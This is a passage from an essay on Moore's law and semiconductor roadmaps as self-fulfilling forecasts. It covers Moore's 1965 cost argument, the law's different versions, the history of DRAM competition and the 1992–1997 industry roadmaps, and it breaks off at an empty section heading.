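# Moore's Law and Semiconductor Roadmaps as Self-Fulfilling Forecasts, and What They Suggest About AI-Generated Research Forecasts

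## What did Gordon Moore predict, and what makes a forecast self-fulfilling?

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a leading computer chip doubles at a regular interval, between one and two years depending on the version. Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later a co-founder of Intel, published the first version in April 1965. Semiconductor firms came to plan by it, and from 1992 the industry wrote joint roadmaps that scheduled improvements at that pace. Many people in the business, including Moore, have called it a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning that chips improved at the predicted rate partly because someone had predicted it. If they are right, a forecast can coordinate an industry, which matters more now that AI systems can write forecasts of which research will succeed. But people use "self-fulfilling" to make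 several different claims and "Moore's law" to refer to at least three different forecasts.

### Chips and how factories make them

A transistor is a tiny electrical switch that controls the flow of current through a material such as silicon. It replaced the vacuum tube, and Schaller (1996) explains in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* that its great advantage was that engineers could keep making it smaller. An integrated circuit, or chip, is a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors, other components, and the wiring between them. Factories make many chips at once on a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, then cut it up. They discard the defective chips, and the share that work is called the yield.

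Manufacturers shape the components by photolithography, in which a machine projects a pattern of light onto the wafer and chemical steps then etch or deposit material according to that pattern. The finest line the machine can print limits how small a component can be. A technology node is one generation of this equipment and its materials, and engineers historically named each node after its smallest feature, such as 250 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Flamm (2004), in *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*, puts the typical gap between nodes at three years and the typical reduction in feature size at 30 percent. Because a component's length and width both shrink to 0.7 of their previous size, it takes up about half the area on the new node (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49).

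DRAM (dynamic random access memory) is the standard memory chip in computers. The first, in 1970, held 1,024 bits. Chipmakers sold DRAMs in very large numbers and usually tried new manufacturing technology on them first, so the capacity of the latest DRAM became the usual measure of progress.

### The 1965 argument was about cost

Integrated circuits were hard to sell in the mid-1960s. The military bought most of them, and they cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts. In *Moore's Law at 40* (2006), Moore recalled that critics also objected about yield. Factories made single transistors at yields of 10 to 20 percent, so critics calculated that a circuit with eight transistors, each at 20 percent, would have a yield of 0.2 to the eighth power, or about three working circuits in a million.

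In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) predicted how many components a circuit should hold to minimize the cost of each one. For simple circuits, the cost per component falls nearly in proportion as the number rises, because a package costs about the same however many components it holds. But each extra component also makes a fatal defect more likely, and past some point the cost of rejected circuits outweighs the saving. Moore estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components in 1965, and expected that number to reach about 1,000 by 1970, with each component then costing a tenth as much.

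A crude model (not Moore's own) shows why the most economical number of components per chip changes. Suppose a chip costs a fixed amount C to make, whether or not it works, and each of its n components works with probability p, independently of the rest. The yield is then pⁿ, and the cost per component on a working chip is C / (n × pⁿ), which is lowest when n is roughly 1/(1 − p). If one component in 50 fails, the cost per component is lowest on a chip with about 50 components. If one in 1,000 fails, it is lowest on a chip with about 1,000, where each component costs a twentieth as much. Better manufacturing therefore makes components cheaper and makes bigger circuits the most economical ones to build.

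Moore's forecast was a straight line, on a scale of powers of two, through very few points. The Computer History Museum's *1965* counts five, covering 1959 to 1964, while Schaller counts three. By Moore's later account, the line began with a single transistor in 1959 and ended with a device of about sixty components, then still in Fairchild's laboratory. One component is 2⁰ and sixty is close to 2⁶, or 64, so the number had doubled about once a year for six years. Moore extended the line for another ten years. Ten more doublings give 2¹⁶, or 65,536, which his article rounds to 65,000 components by 1975.

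Moore thought a chip with 65,000 components was feasible with the tools of the day. Existing tolerances allowed a quarter of a million components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in a quarter of a square inch. He thought yields could rise as high as was worth paying for, and that this would take only engineering effort, not fundamental research. His forecast was therefore about what people would find worthwhile to do, and a forecast can influence those choices.

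Moore's prediction held up well. In an interview that Intel published for the law's 40th anniversary, he counted nine doublings in the decade instead of the predicted ten, as the Computer History Museum reports in *The 40th Anniversary of Moore's Law with Gordon Moore and Carver Mead*. The museum also quotes him calling the prediction "a lucky extrapolation". With one doubling missing, the outcome was half the forecast, which is close for a projected thousandfold rise.

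### Three versions of the law

In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975), Moore lowered the rate and suggested a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, because he expected one source of past gains, cleverer use of the space on the chip, to run out. DRAMs then improved faster than that, with each generation typically holding four times as much data as the last and arriving three years after it. That pace became the popular version of Moore's Law, usually quoted as a doubling every 18 months.

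The origin of the 18-month figure is somewhat unclear. *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2015) credits a rough calculation by Dave House of Intel. Flamm observes that 18 months is the average of Moore's two published figures. Schaller attributes it to Moore's 1975 revision. That must be a mistake, because the 1975 text gives two years and Moore repeatedly denied saying 18 months.

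The differences between these similar-sounding versions compound, because a count that doubles every T years grows in t years by a factor of 2 to the power t/T.

| Version | Growth per year | Growth over 10 years | 64 components become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every year (1965) | 100% | 1,024 times | 65,536 |
| Doubling every two years (1975) | 41% | 32 times | 2,048 |
| Fourfold every three years (DRAM) | 59% | about 102 times | about 6,500 |

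Over thirty years, the predictions of the two slower versions differ by a factor of 32, so anyone who wants to show that the industry fulfilled Moore's law has to say which version they mean. Also, a forecast that people adjust after seeing the results will look accurate whether or not it influenced anybody.

No version of Moore's Law is a statement about price. A chip with four times the components could be, as Flamm puts it, the size of a full-sized pizza, and each component might cost more than before. Calculating price from the component count requires extra assumptions. For example, if a new node every three years halves the area of a component while the count quadruples, the chip doubles in area. If processing a given area of silicon costs the same as before, the cost per component halves in three years, falling by about 21 percent a year.

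### What "self-fulfilling" means

By the 1990s Moore had begun to talk about the law as a cause. Schaller quotes him as saying in 1996 that once something like it gets established, "it becomes more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". His reason was that everyone in the industry recognised that a firm would fall behind its competitors if it left the curve. A year later, in a *Scientific American* interview published as *Gordon E. Moore*, he said much the same but limited the claim to "one respect".

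The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from the American sociologist Robert Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when a false rumour of its insolvency leads depositors to rush to withdraw their money. He defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a belief that is false at first but leads people to behave in a new way that makes it true. He adds that this does not happen in nature, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit. He also mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy" or self-defeating forecast, which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

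Moore's law probably does not meet Merton's strict definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy, which requires a prediction to be false when it is made. Chips would have had to depart from Moore's 1965 curve if he had not published it. That is a strong claim, because the curve extended six years of data.

A looser definition fits better. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling if making it public raises the probability of the predicted event. In its example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes in an election, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of one in 1,024. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for him. His chance of winning rises to 1,023 in 1,024, but a definition that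 required certainty would still exclude this case. Nearly everything in industry involves this sort of chance, so for chips the useful question is whether publishing the curve made the predicted pace more likely, and by how much.

Kopec also argues that when a forecast affects its own outcome, its success is no longer straightforward evidence that the forecaster understood the world. In one of his examples, an analyst predicts that candidate X will win because he believes that a certain voter favours X. If he keeps the prediction to himself, X is three times as likely to win if the belief is true as if it is false. If announcing it sways a second voter towards X, the ratio drops to two, and a win for X supports the belief less. In other set-ups, publishing the forecast strengthens the evidence. So we cannot judge from the long success of Moore's law alone how much insight there was in the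 original line.

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, would object to using the term for chips, because he requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what is going on. Depositors in a bank run think they are reacting to a weak bank and do not see that they are making it weak. British drivers also keep left because they expect others to, but they know this, so Biggs calls it a self-enforcing convention. Chip engineers in the 1990s look more like the drivers, because they kept following the curve even after Moore explained the mechanism to journalists. I think Biggs has a point about the word, though the looser sense is now too common to give up. His distinction also matters in practice, because a forecast can work as a convention even when everyone understands why it comes true.

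Publishing a forecast can also change the outcome without making the forecast come true. In his 2006 retrospective, Moore says that once firms fully recognised that new process generations arrived every three years, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another. He considers this a strong example of awareness of the trend driving the industry, and he may well be right. If so, the three-year forecast proved wrong because firms knew about it.

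### Forecast, target and commitment

The same number can be a forecast, a target or a commitment. "65,000 components by 1975" is a forecast if it states what someone expects to happen, and it is judged by whether it turns out to be right. It becomes a target when a firm decides to aim for it. A firm may sensibly set a target higher than anyone expects it to reach, so missing the target does not show that anyone predicted badly. The number becomes a commitment once the firm has spent money, signed contracts or made promises that would be hard to break.

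A forecast alone does not determine which targets to adopt. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) argue that decisions about AI also depend on decision-makers' objectives, options, constraints and attitudes to risk, so two decision-makers can accept the same forecast and act differently.

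Moore's curve played all these roles in turn. Moore recalled in 2006 that the industry did not at first analyse its pace explicitly. Later it saw the pattern and "deliberately tried to continue it", and the roadmaps eventually made that a formal goal. In the 1997 interview, he said the people writing the roadmap were trying to get the industry to commit the resources. But if firms would have made the same investments without the curve, because customers wanted denser chips and rivals were about to sell them, then the forecast only described progress that those investments produced.

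### The missing comparison

Calling Moore's law self-fulfilling is therefore a claim about how chips would have improved if nobody had published the curve. A close match between forecast and outcome cannot establish that claim, because an accurate forecast matches the outcome even if it influences nobody.

Some of the progress owed nothing to the article's publication, since the count had already doubled about once a year from 1959 to 1965. Moore was also not the only forecaster. He recalled that Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted at a 1964 engineering conference that a single wafer would hold 250,000 logic gates (small circuits that each perform one logical operation). Moore's team was then struggling to make a handful, and he thought the figure ridiculous, but the industry later reached it. Without the 1965 article, somebody else might have drawn a similar line. The relevant comparison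 for coordination is therefore a world without any shared curve, not just one without Moore's article.

Walden Rhines, a former chief executive of the chip-design software firm Mentor Graphics, argues that the improvement would have come anyway. *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* (Van Gerven, 2023) explains his reasoning. Almost anything becomes cheaper to make as manufacturers make more of it. From vacuum tubes through single transistors to chips, the cost of an electronic switch has fallen by a steady percentage each time the total ever produced has grown by a given percentage. On this view, even engineers cut off from the West would have found the same exponential trend. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, argues instead that nothing about the law was inevitable, and that engineers and companies kept it going because they saw the benefits and feared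 falling behind.

Rhines's data give good reason to doubt that the forecast created the progress, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it affected the speed. A learning curve relates cost to cumulative output, while Moore's law relates component count to time. Output accumulates only as fast as firms build factories and find customers. Firms' decisions about how fast to expand depend partly on what each expects the others to do, so a published curve could have changed those decisions.

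## Did firms build to Moore's law before there was a roadmap?

Between 1965 and 1991 the chip industry had Moore's curve but no joint schedule built on it, so those years give a rough test of whether the curve alone could set the pace. The popular story that firms planned their products by the curve and so made it come true fairly describes Moore's own companies, but there is much less evidence that other firms did this. Moore also revised the curve when he expected the industry to depart from it.

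### Five explanations for a steady pace

In *Knowing Machines* (1996), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie argues that technical trends last partly because engineers expect them to. His main example is supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, designers roughly agreed on how fast supercomputers would improve, for instance tenfold every five years. The designer of the ETA10 told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by using several processors at once. The shared expectation also kept designers from aiming higher, because a faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail. MacKenzie remarks that hardly anyone had studied the causes of Moore's law, so his book offers a mechanism that might apply to chips but little evidence that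 it did.

The historian Christophe Lécuyer, in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), describes Moore's law as a tool that Moore designed to push his engineers, sell chips and beat other firms. Ethan Mollick, in *Establishing Moore's Law* (2006), gives more weight to pressure from competitors, saying that a chipmaker could not delay a new generation of chips because rivals would take the market.

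David Brock, another historian, compares Moore's law to a law passed by Congress. Cyrus Mody's *IEEE Spectrum* essay *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that Brock means the industry's leading institutions agreed to keep up the pace because it helped them coordinate. A new manufacturing process needs tools and materials from many companies, and changing one step forces changes in the steps around it. Firms can aim for the same pace even though they cannot see all of one another's work.

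Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, doubts that belief can explain so much. In *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* (2009), on his blog The Technium, he points out that such trends often begin before anyone notices them. The density of magnetic disks began rising exponentially in 1956, decades before anyone named a law after it. He also asks why belief had not produced the same improvement in batteries and solar panels. Solar panels have become far cheaper since 2009, which weakens the solar example. Kelly concludes that the improvement comes from the physics of making things smaller, though he grants that money and regulation can change its speed.

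These explanations overlap, but they lead to different expectations about the years before the roadmap.

| What kept up the pace | What the record before 1992 should contain |
|---|---|
| Shared belief (MacKenzie) | Designers across the industry take the expected rate as their target, and aim neither much lower nor much higher |
| A manager's tool (Lécuyer) | The curve appears in the plans and sales efforts of Moore's firms, whether or not their rivals plan by it |
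| Competition (Mollick) | The pace is loose when competition is weak. When it is strong, a firm that slips loses its market and the pace continues without it |
| An agreed convention (Brock) | Chipmakers and their suppliers knowingly settle on common dates |
| The technology itself (Kelly) | Improvement starts before anyone draws the curve and continues whatever people believe |

### Moore used the curve and promoted it to others

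Lécuyer's evidence includes Moore's papers at Stanford and interviews with engineers in the United States and Japan. In his account, Moore used the law at Fairchild, and later at Intel, to drive improvements in both chips and manufacturing processes. The law was also a sales tool, presumably because a customer who expects denser and cheaper chips next year has a reason to design products around them now.

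Other firms had plenty of chances to hear about the curve. Lécuyer says Moore and his closest associates promoted the law so heavily because Intel could stay on the curve only if other companies developed the materials and machines it needed. Carver Mead, a Caltech engineer who had worked out for Moore how far transistors could shrink, toured electronics companies, universities and the military to persuade people that smaller devices would work better. Kelly quotes Mead recalling that he collected a new version of the plot from Moore before each trip. Mead thought the law depended on what people allowed themselves to believe was possible. This encouragement may well have mattered, but it is a much weaker influence than a target with a date.

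In a 2005 interview with Mollick, Moore said of the 1975 version of his forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it". This counts against the popular story that firms did, but it is hard to reconcile with Lécuyer's account of Intel. Perhaps Moore meant the industry at large, or was being modest thirty years later. Where memory and documents from the time conflict, the documents are better evidence.

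Even a firm that planned by Moore's curve could not always keep to it. From 1965 to 1968, just after Moore published his forecast, the industry failed to make chips as complex as the curve required. Moore's explanation, as reported in Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), had little to do with manufacturing. Complex chips needed more external connections than packages could hold, and they tended to be unique to one system. Moore remembered discussing how to design and test several hundred new types a week, in batches of perhaps 10 to 100, which were too small to pay for the design work.

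Calculators and memory chips got the industry out of this trouble by spreading the cost of each design over many copies. An electronic calculator needed only about four chips and sold in large numbers. A memory chip repeats one simple cell thousands of times, and almost any computer can use it. Moore admitted in 1979 that the industry had worked around its earlier problems rather than solved them. His belief in the curve may have helped him choose memory as Intel's first business. If so, the forecast affected the outcome through one firm's choice of product. But the forecast was public throughout the shortfall and did not prevent it.

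### How the curve kept its good record

The shortfall is hard to see in the usual graphs. When Moore presented an updated plot in 1975, he joined a few points from the early 1960s to a cluster from the early 1970s and included no chips from 1965 to 1968. He explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the possible limit. Mollick thinks the omission was reasonable because Moore wanted to chart what manufacturing could achieve. But in 1977 Robert Noyce, Moore's co-founder at Intel, reprinted the graph in *Science* and *Scientific American* with a label that no longer restricted it to "complex" circuits. The graph then appeared to show nearly twenty years of unbroken growth in chips generally. Mollick suspects that these articles established the law's reputation for accuracy, though he calls his evidence circumstantial.

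Moore's 1975 revision also depended on the charge-coupled device (CCD), a new kind of memory that failed as a product. He attributed a 640-fold increase in components per chip since 1959 to chips about 20 times larger in area and finer features that packed components about 32 times more densely. Reaching some 64,000 components took another factor of 100, which he credited to clever design that wasted less of the chip. He thought this source of progress would run out because Intel was about to sell CCD memory, which left almost no space to save. Without the factor of 100, the number of components would have doubled about every 21 months over those sixteen years, close to the two years he then forecast.

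Moore expected the change of pace to arrive by about 1980, drawing on inside knowledge of CCD memories that customers could not yet buy. But the memories proved too sensitive to natural background radiation and Intel withdrew them, so growth slowed almost at once. Mollick finds that Moore was about right on the new slope, but the number of components was lower than he had predicted.

Tuomi also objects to how Moore counted the CCD's components. The chip stored 16,384 bits, and Moore plotted it at around 32,000 components but did his arithmetic as if it had 64,000. On a strict reading, then, no chip fulfilled his 1965 prediction of 65,000 components by 1975. The objection is fair, but its importance is limited. A DRAM of the same capacity, which arrived at about the same time, needed one transistor and one capacitor for each bit, or about 32,000 components. That agrees with Moore's later count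 of nine doublings rather than ten.

Mollick also measured how regular the pace became, using 43 data points for DRAMs from five generations sold between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. He plotted the number of transistors per square millimetre against the year of volume production. An exponential curve accounted for 76 percent of the variation, and density doubled about every 26 months. He describes this as growth of 31 percent a year, which fits only as a continuously compounded rate (ln 2 ÷ 0.31 is about 2.2 years, or 27 months). If density rose 31 percent from one year to the next, it would take about 31 months to double, and doubling in 26 months requires a rise of about 38 percent a year.

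Mollick's rate, a doubling every 26 months, is slower than the usual DRAM pace of four times the memory every three years because he measured density, not memory per chip. At his rate, density grows about 2.6 times in three years, so a chip with four times the memory would also have to be about 50% larger. None of Moore's published forecasts gave 26 months as the doubling time. People applied the name "Moore's law" to a pace the industry had already reached, so the good fit is poor evidence that anyone had aimed at it.

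Tuomi goes further and denies that the law ever drove the industry. He found that transistor counts on Intel's microprocessors doubled roughly every 22 months in the 1970s, with large irregularities, and roughly every 33 months after the 80386 family of the 1980s. If Intel had built to the curve, one would expect steadier growth. However, Tuomi counted every processor Intel sold, including cheap variants, while Moore's curve by then concerned only the most complex chips. His data therefore show that the law did not govern Intel's whole catalogue, but it may still have guided the leading products.

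### The three-year generation and the 64K memory chip

Memory chips followed a simpler pattern. In *World Top Position in DRAM*, a memoir of his years running memory projects at Hitachi, Tsugio Makimoto writes that from 1970 a new generation arrived every three years, with four times the capacity of the last. The pattern resembles Moore's law but is more definite, because a manager could use it to predict the next product and roughly when it was due. Counting from Intel's 1,024-bit (1K) chip of 1970, the 4K chip would be due in 1973, the 16K in 1976, the 64K in 1979 and the 256K in 1982.

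Japanese firms were behind for the first few generations of DRAM. Hitachi made its first 1K DRAM in 1973, three years after Intel. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, in *Manufacturers in Japan enter the DRAM market and integration densities are improved*, says they also lagged at 4K and 16K, while the lead passed between American firms, from Intel to Texas Instruments and then to Mostek. In 1975 Japan's state telephone company began a project to develop very dense chips. In 1976 the trade ministry brought Fujitsu, Hitachi, Toshiba, NEC and Mitsubishi together in a second project, and according to Mollick the government paid 40 percent of its cost.

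The American and Japanese firms then approached the 64K chip differently. Several American firms tried to introduce new designs and processes that would also prepare them for the 256K generation, but they ran into unexpected problems and fell behind. Japanese firms mostly improved their existing 16K designs. Hitachi started its 64K project on 4 July 1978, with support from across the company, and announced a finished design in May 1979. It took enquiries from computer makers including IBM through 1980 and began to raise production at the start of 1981.

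In July 1981 the research firm Dataquest put Hitachi's quarterly output at 200,000 chips, ahead of Motorola with 125,000 and Fujitsu with 100,000. According to Makimoto, *Fortune* reported in December that Japanese firms held 69.5 percent of the 64K market. Mollick says that the Japanese beat American firms to market by almost two years, but this cannot be true of every American firm, since Motorola was second in the world. He notes that Motorola and Texas Instruments kept up by redesigning their chips quickly and at enormous cost.

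Mollick argues that if only American firms had been making DRAMs, their delays would have postponed the 64K generation, and progress would have fallen behind Moore's law. Instead the new chip came out roughly when people expected it. Competition made it expensive to be late, because whoever reached volume production first could lower costs and prices before others arrived. Trying to get too far ahead was also expensive, because it delayed the current product.

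His argument probably overstates the role of foreign competition. The 4K and 16K chips had also arrived at three-year intervals, when American firms still dominated the market. But those firms were competing hard with one another, and the market leader changed with every generation, so his general point about competition still holds.

The next step, the 256K chip, came a little late by the three-year rhythm. By June 1983 six Japanese firms were shipping samples to large customers and expected full production within a year or two, according to the newspaper report *256K RAM chip samples out*. It is hard to judge exactly how late a chip was, because its announcement, first samples and volume production can be years apart. Tuomi observes that one could date the 16K DRAM to 1976, when it became available, or to 1983, based on the number shipped.

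Intel, where Moore had made the curve part of management, did badly in the same market. Richard Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace* puts its share of DRAM sales at over 80 percent in the 1970s and 2 or 3 percent by 1984. Intel then left the business. Moore recalled that the company had a leading one-megabit chip ready, but that mass-producing it would have required about $400 million in new factories when nobody was making money from memory. So Intel dropped out even though it had the technology to stay on the curve, and other firms kept developing DRAM.

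### What the record supports

For memory chips, competition explains the years before 1992 better than the other accounts do. It explains why the 64K generation arrived even though many American firms fell behind, and why the pace continued after Intel left the market. Disk drives had a similar history. According to Kelly, IBM dominated that industry and for about 35 years improved its disk density by about 25 percent a year, a rate that protected its profits. When smaller competitors improved faster, IBM ordered an increase to 60 percent a year, which cut the doubling time from about three years to a year and a half.

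Lécuyer's reading is probably right about how Moore's firms, Fairchild and Intel, behaved, but it doesn't explain why memory chips kept improving after Intel had lost nearly all of that market.

Kelly is right that the improvement began before Moore's article, and shrinking a transistor brings large gains that most technologies cannot match. But the technology did not determine the pace of improvement, as the shortfall of 1965 to 1968 shows. Smaller transistors also did not automatically lead to denser chips, because engineers at first drew circuits by hand, and twice the transistors took about twice the engineers. Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project*, a 2022 blog post, estimates that without the design software of the 1980s, chips would have stalled at around 150,000 transistors. That figure is a guess, but someone clearly had to choose to pay for the software.

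MacKenzie's idea holds up better if the shared belief was that a new memory generation would arrive every three years, rather than Moore's curve. A firm that wants to avoid being late to market has to guess when its rivals will arrive. In 1978 Hitachi committed to a chip that it would not sell in volume until 1981, and the three-year cycle could have given it and its competitors a common guess. The effects of competition and expectation are hard to separate because each firm's best date depended on the dates it expected from the others. There was no equally competitive memory industry without such a cycle to compare against.

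Brock's idea of Moore's law as an agreed convention has the least support for the period before 1992, at least if the convention was about dates. DRAM makers did coordinate then, but on product specifications rather than timing. In the 4K generation they had sold incompatible chips with 16, 18 or 22 pins, and Hitachi developed six series trying to keep up. From 1976 Makimoto attended standards meetings in the United States, and the industry strengthened its work on common specifications to avoid the same confusion in later generations. Those meetings settled the features of a memory chip that mattered to customers, but makers of lithography machines and chemicals did not learn from them what the next factory would need, or when. Brock, quoted by Kelly, credits the roadmap of the 1990s with turning the law "from a prediction to a self-fulfilling prophecy", which implies that it was still mostly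 a prediction before the roadmap.

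## How did industry roadmaps turn the forecast into a schedule?

Before 1992, a firm that made lithography machines had to guess what line width its customers would want, in which year, and on what size of wafer. The US chip industry then began to write down common answers in the National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (NTRS). Its organisers assumed that chips would keep improving at the historical pace for another 15 years, and asked what each part of a factory would have to achieve for that to happen.

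The most detailed account of the roadmap process is Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* (2004), which covers it up to the 1994 edition. Both helped run the process. William Spencer headed SEMATECH, the research consortium of US chipmakers, and Thomas Seidel led the 1992 working group on chip wiring. They wrote around 1995, so they are a good source on the procedure but could not yet know how well it would work.

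### The workshops that came first

SEMATECH's future members started planning before the consortium moved into its site in Austin, Texas. About 20 of their planners ran a series of workshops from June 1987 to March 1988. At the first, in Monterey, California, they set a goal of making US manufacturers competitive by 1990 to 1993 and chose topics for about 30 detailed workshops.

At the lithography workshop, planners considered the masks, light-sensitive coatings and measuring instruments that each printing technology, including X-rays, would need. New machines took so long to develop that firms had to choose a technology soon if they wanted to print 350-nanometre lines by 1993. The planners did not foresee that the industry would decide, as late as 1994, to print those lines with ultraviolet light from mercury lamps.

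SEMATECH based its first five-year plan on these workshops, and it had the money to carry it out. *Government as Network Catalyst* (Whetsell, Siciliano and colleagues, 2019) reports that SEMATECH's 14 founding firms had about 80 percent of US chipmaking capacity, and that the federal government matched the members' share with $100 million a year from 1987 to 1996.

The next attempt, MicroTech 2000, was more ambitious. In April 1991 a federal advisory committee and the White House science office brought nearly 100 people to Research Triangle Park, North Carolina, to ask whether US firms could develop a 120-nanometre process ahead of existing forecasts. The participants planned backwards from one product, a one-gigabit SRAM (static random access memory, which is faster than DRAM but takes up more space). They concluded that the industry could develop the process by 2000, roughly one generation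 early. Many people in the industry agreed that the technology could move faster but doubted that doing so would be profitable.

The advisory committee was about to close, so it asked the chipmakers' trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to take over the work. Moore chaired the SIA's technology committee, and his discussions with one of the two authors led to a group to update the MicroTech report. The new group dropped the accelerated timetable. The MicroTech report had scheduled the one-gigabit SRAM for 2000, but the first national roadmap, in 1992, moved it to 2004.

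In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer credits Moore and his associates with establishing the roadmaps to set the direction and pace of innovation. Moore did lead the effort, but he took over a project the government had helped to start, and his group went back to the industry's usual pace.

### Extending the curve and working backwards

To produce the 1992 roadmap, the organisers drew up a table of overall characteristics for each chip generation up to 2007. The table covered only CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. They then gave it to 11 working groups, on subjects such as lithography, wiring, packaging and factory design. Each group drafted what its field would need and revised the draft with its members. The organisers circulated a new draft and listed the main disagreements before anyone travelled to meet in person.

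In November 1992 about 200 people from companies, universities and government met for three days in Irving, Texas, with Moore as chair. They alternated between group meetings and joint sessions, because a decision in one field could change the requirements in another. The lithography group, for example, had to consult the people responsible for wiring and materials. They held an open debate at the end on anything still unsettled. The SIA published the results in 1993 and distributed them free worldwide.

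These rows from the 1992 table show the frame within which the groups worked.

| Start of production | 1992 | 1995 | 1998 | 2001 | 2004 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature (nm) | 500 | 350 | 250 | 180 | 120 | 100 |
| DRAM capacity | 16 Mb | 64 Mb | 256 Mb | 1 Gb | 4 Gb | 16 Gb |
| DRAM chip area (mm²) | 132 | 200 | 320 | 500 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Wafer-processing cost per cm² | $4.00 | $3.90 | $3.80 | $3.70 | $3.60 | $3.50 |

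The capacity row shows the popular version of Moore's law, a fourfold increase every three years. The other rows turn that increase into tasks for particular specialists. Between 1992 and 1995, lithographers had to shrink features to 0.7 of their former width, so that about twice as many memory cells would fit in the same area. Factory engineers had to make chips about 1.5 times as large without more defects, which would bring the total to about three times as many cells. To reach four times, circuit designers had to make each cell about a quarter smaller again by arranging it better.

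The organisers also set a budget for processing a wafer, which Spencer and Seidel describe as a first for an industry roadmap. The organisers allotted 35 percent to lithography, 25 percent to metal layers and etching, 20 percent to cleaning and stripping, 15 percent to furnaces and ion implanters, and 5 percent to measurement. The budget excluded packaging, testing and design. Lithography's share was $1.40 per square centimetre in 1992 and was to fall to about $1.23 by 2007, for lines a fifth as wide. A new technique that printed fine enough lines could still fail the requirement if it was too expensive.

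The table also implies a steep fall in the cost of memory. At the 1992 figures, processing the silicon for a 16-megabit DRAM costs $5.28. Processing the 16-gigabit chip of 2007 would cost $35, less than seven times as much for about a thousand times the memory. Ignoring defective chips, the processing cost per bit falls by about 28 percent a year. Spencer and Seidel put the historical fall in the cost of components at 25 to 30 percent a year, so the table extended the trend in cost as well as in components.

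### "No expectation or algorithm for slowing"

The 1994 edition was organised more simply, with one coordinating group and eight working groups. The groups settled most questions beforehand, so the final meeting of almost 300 people in Boulder, Colorado, lasted just one day. The organisers and working groups revised the overall table until its numbers were consistent with one another. The forecast now extended to 70-nanometre features in 2010.

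Many experts doubted that the industry could keep quadrupling the complexity of chips every three years until 2010. But according to Spencer and Seidel, "no expectation or algorithm for slowing was agreed upon", so the coordinating committee kept the old rate. The 1994 roadmap is therefore poor evidence that experts expected Moore's law to hold until 2010. Using a single rate also had a practical benefit, because working groups that each assumed a different slowdown would have produced requirements that did not fit together.

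The SIA subtitled the 1997 edition of *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* "Technology Needs". In this last national version, according to Flamm's *Economic Impacts of International R&D Coordination* (2009), the SIA planned for new nodes every two years instead of three. In April 1998 the SIA invited the industries of Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to join, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). Regional working groups now sent representatives to international working groups. From 1999 these groups rewrote the whole roadmap in odd-numbered years and updated it in even-numbered years, until the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS) replaced it.

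### Marking what nobody knew how to make

A 15-year schedule covers five generations at the three-year pace. In *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps*, a study of the published editions, Irei suggests that the organisers chose this length so that the last generation would need things nobody could yet make. There was also a practical reason to look that far ahead. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2012) notes that researchers had begun work on most of the previous decade's big transistor changes 10 to 15 years before factories used them.

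Later editions coloured the box for each requirement to show how close manufacturers were to meeting it. White meant that they had a solution and were improving it, yellow that they knew of one that could be manufactured, and red that nobody knew of one. A red requirement is a roadmap gap, and engineers called a column of red boxes the "red brick wall".

The DRAM table in the 2001 edition shows how the roadmap could date a gap so far ahead. The table is based on the half-pitch, which is half the distance from one line to the next in a regular pattern. It set the half-pitch at 130 nanometres for 2001, 100 for 2003 and 32 for 2013. Dividing the required cell area by the square of the half-pitch shows how compact the cell had to be. It could occupy eight such squares in 2001, six from 2003 and four from 2013. The first yellow box for cell size fell in 2003 and the first red one in 2013, the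 same years the layout had to change. The 2001 edition projected that the lines would keep getting finer, but it identified no way to build a cell in four squares.

Irei considers this case a success, because researchers had 12 years' warning, found a solution by 2007 and were ready in 2013. Irei's own comparison of editions casts some doubt on this. The 2013 edition gave a cell area of 0.0047 square micrometres for that year, slightly larger than the 0.0041 that the 2001 edition had required. The larger figure is the area of six squares at a half-pitch of 28 nanometres. The 2013 edition put the sudden drop in area that a four-square cell would bring in 2016, and the 2017 edition put it in 2021. The red box correctly marked a hard problem, but it looks as though manufacturers almost reached the target area by printing finer lines than planned, while the four-square cell remained unsolved.

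In 1992 the working groups also listed subjects that affected many parts of the factory but belonged to no department, including contamination, sensors, software and measurement. Firms tended to leave these to support staff, and the 1994 roadmap noted that the subjects had no budget, no management direction, or nobody with the authority to coordinate them. The organisers told every working group to list its needs in these areas, and later created separate working groups for some of these subjects.

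### From a number in the table to a machine

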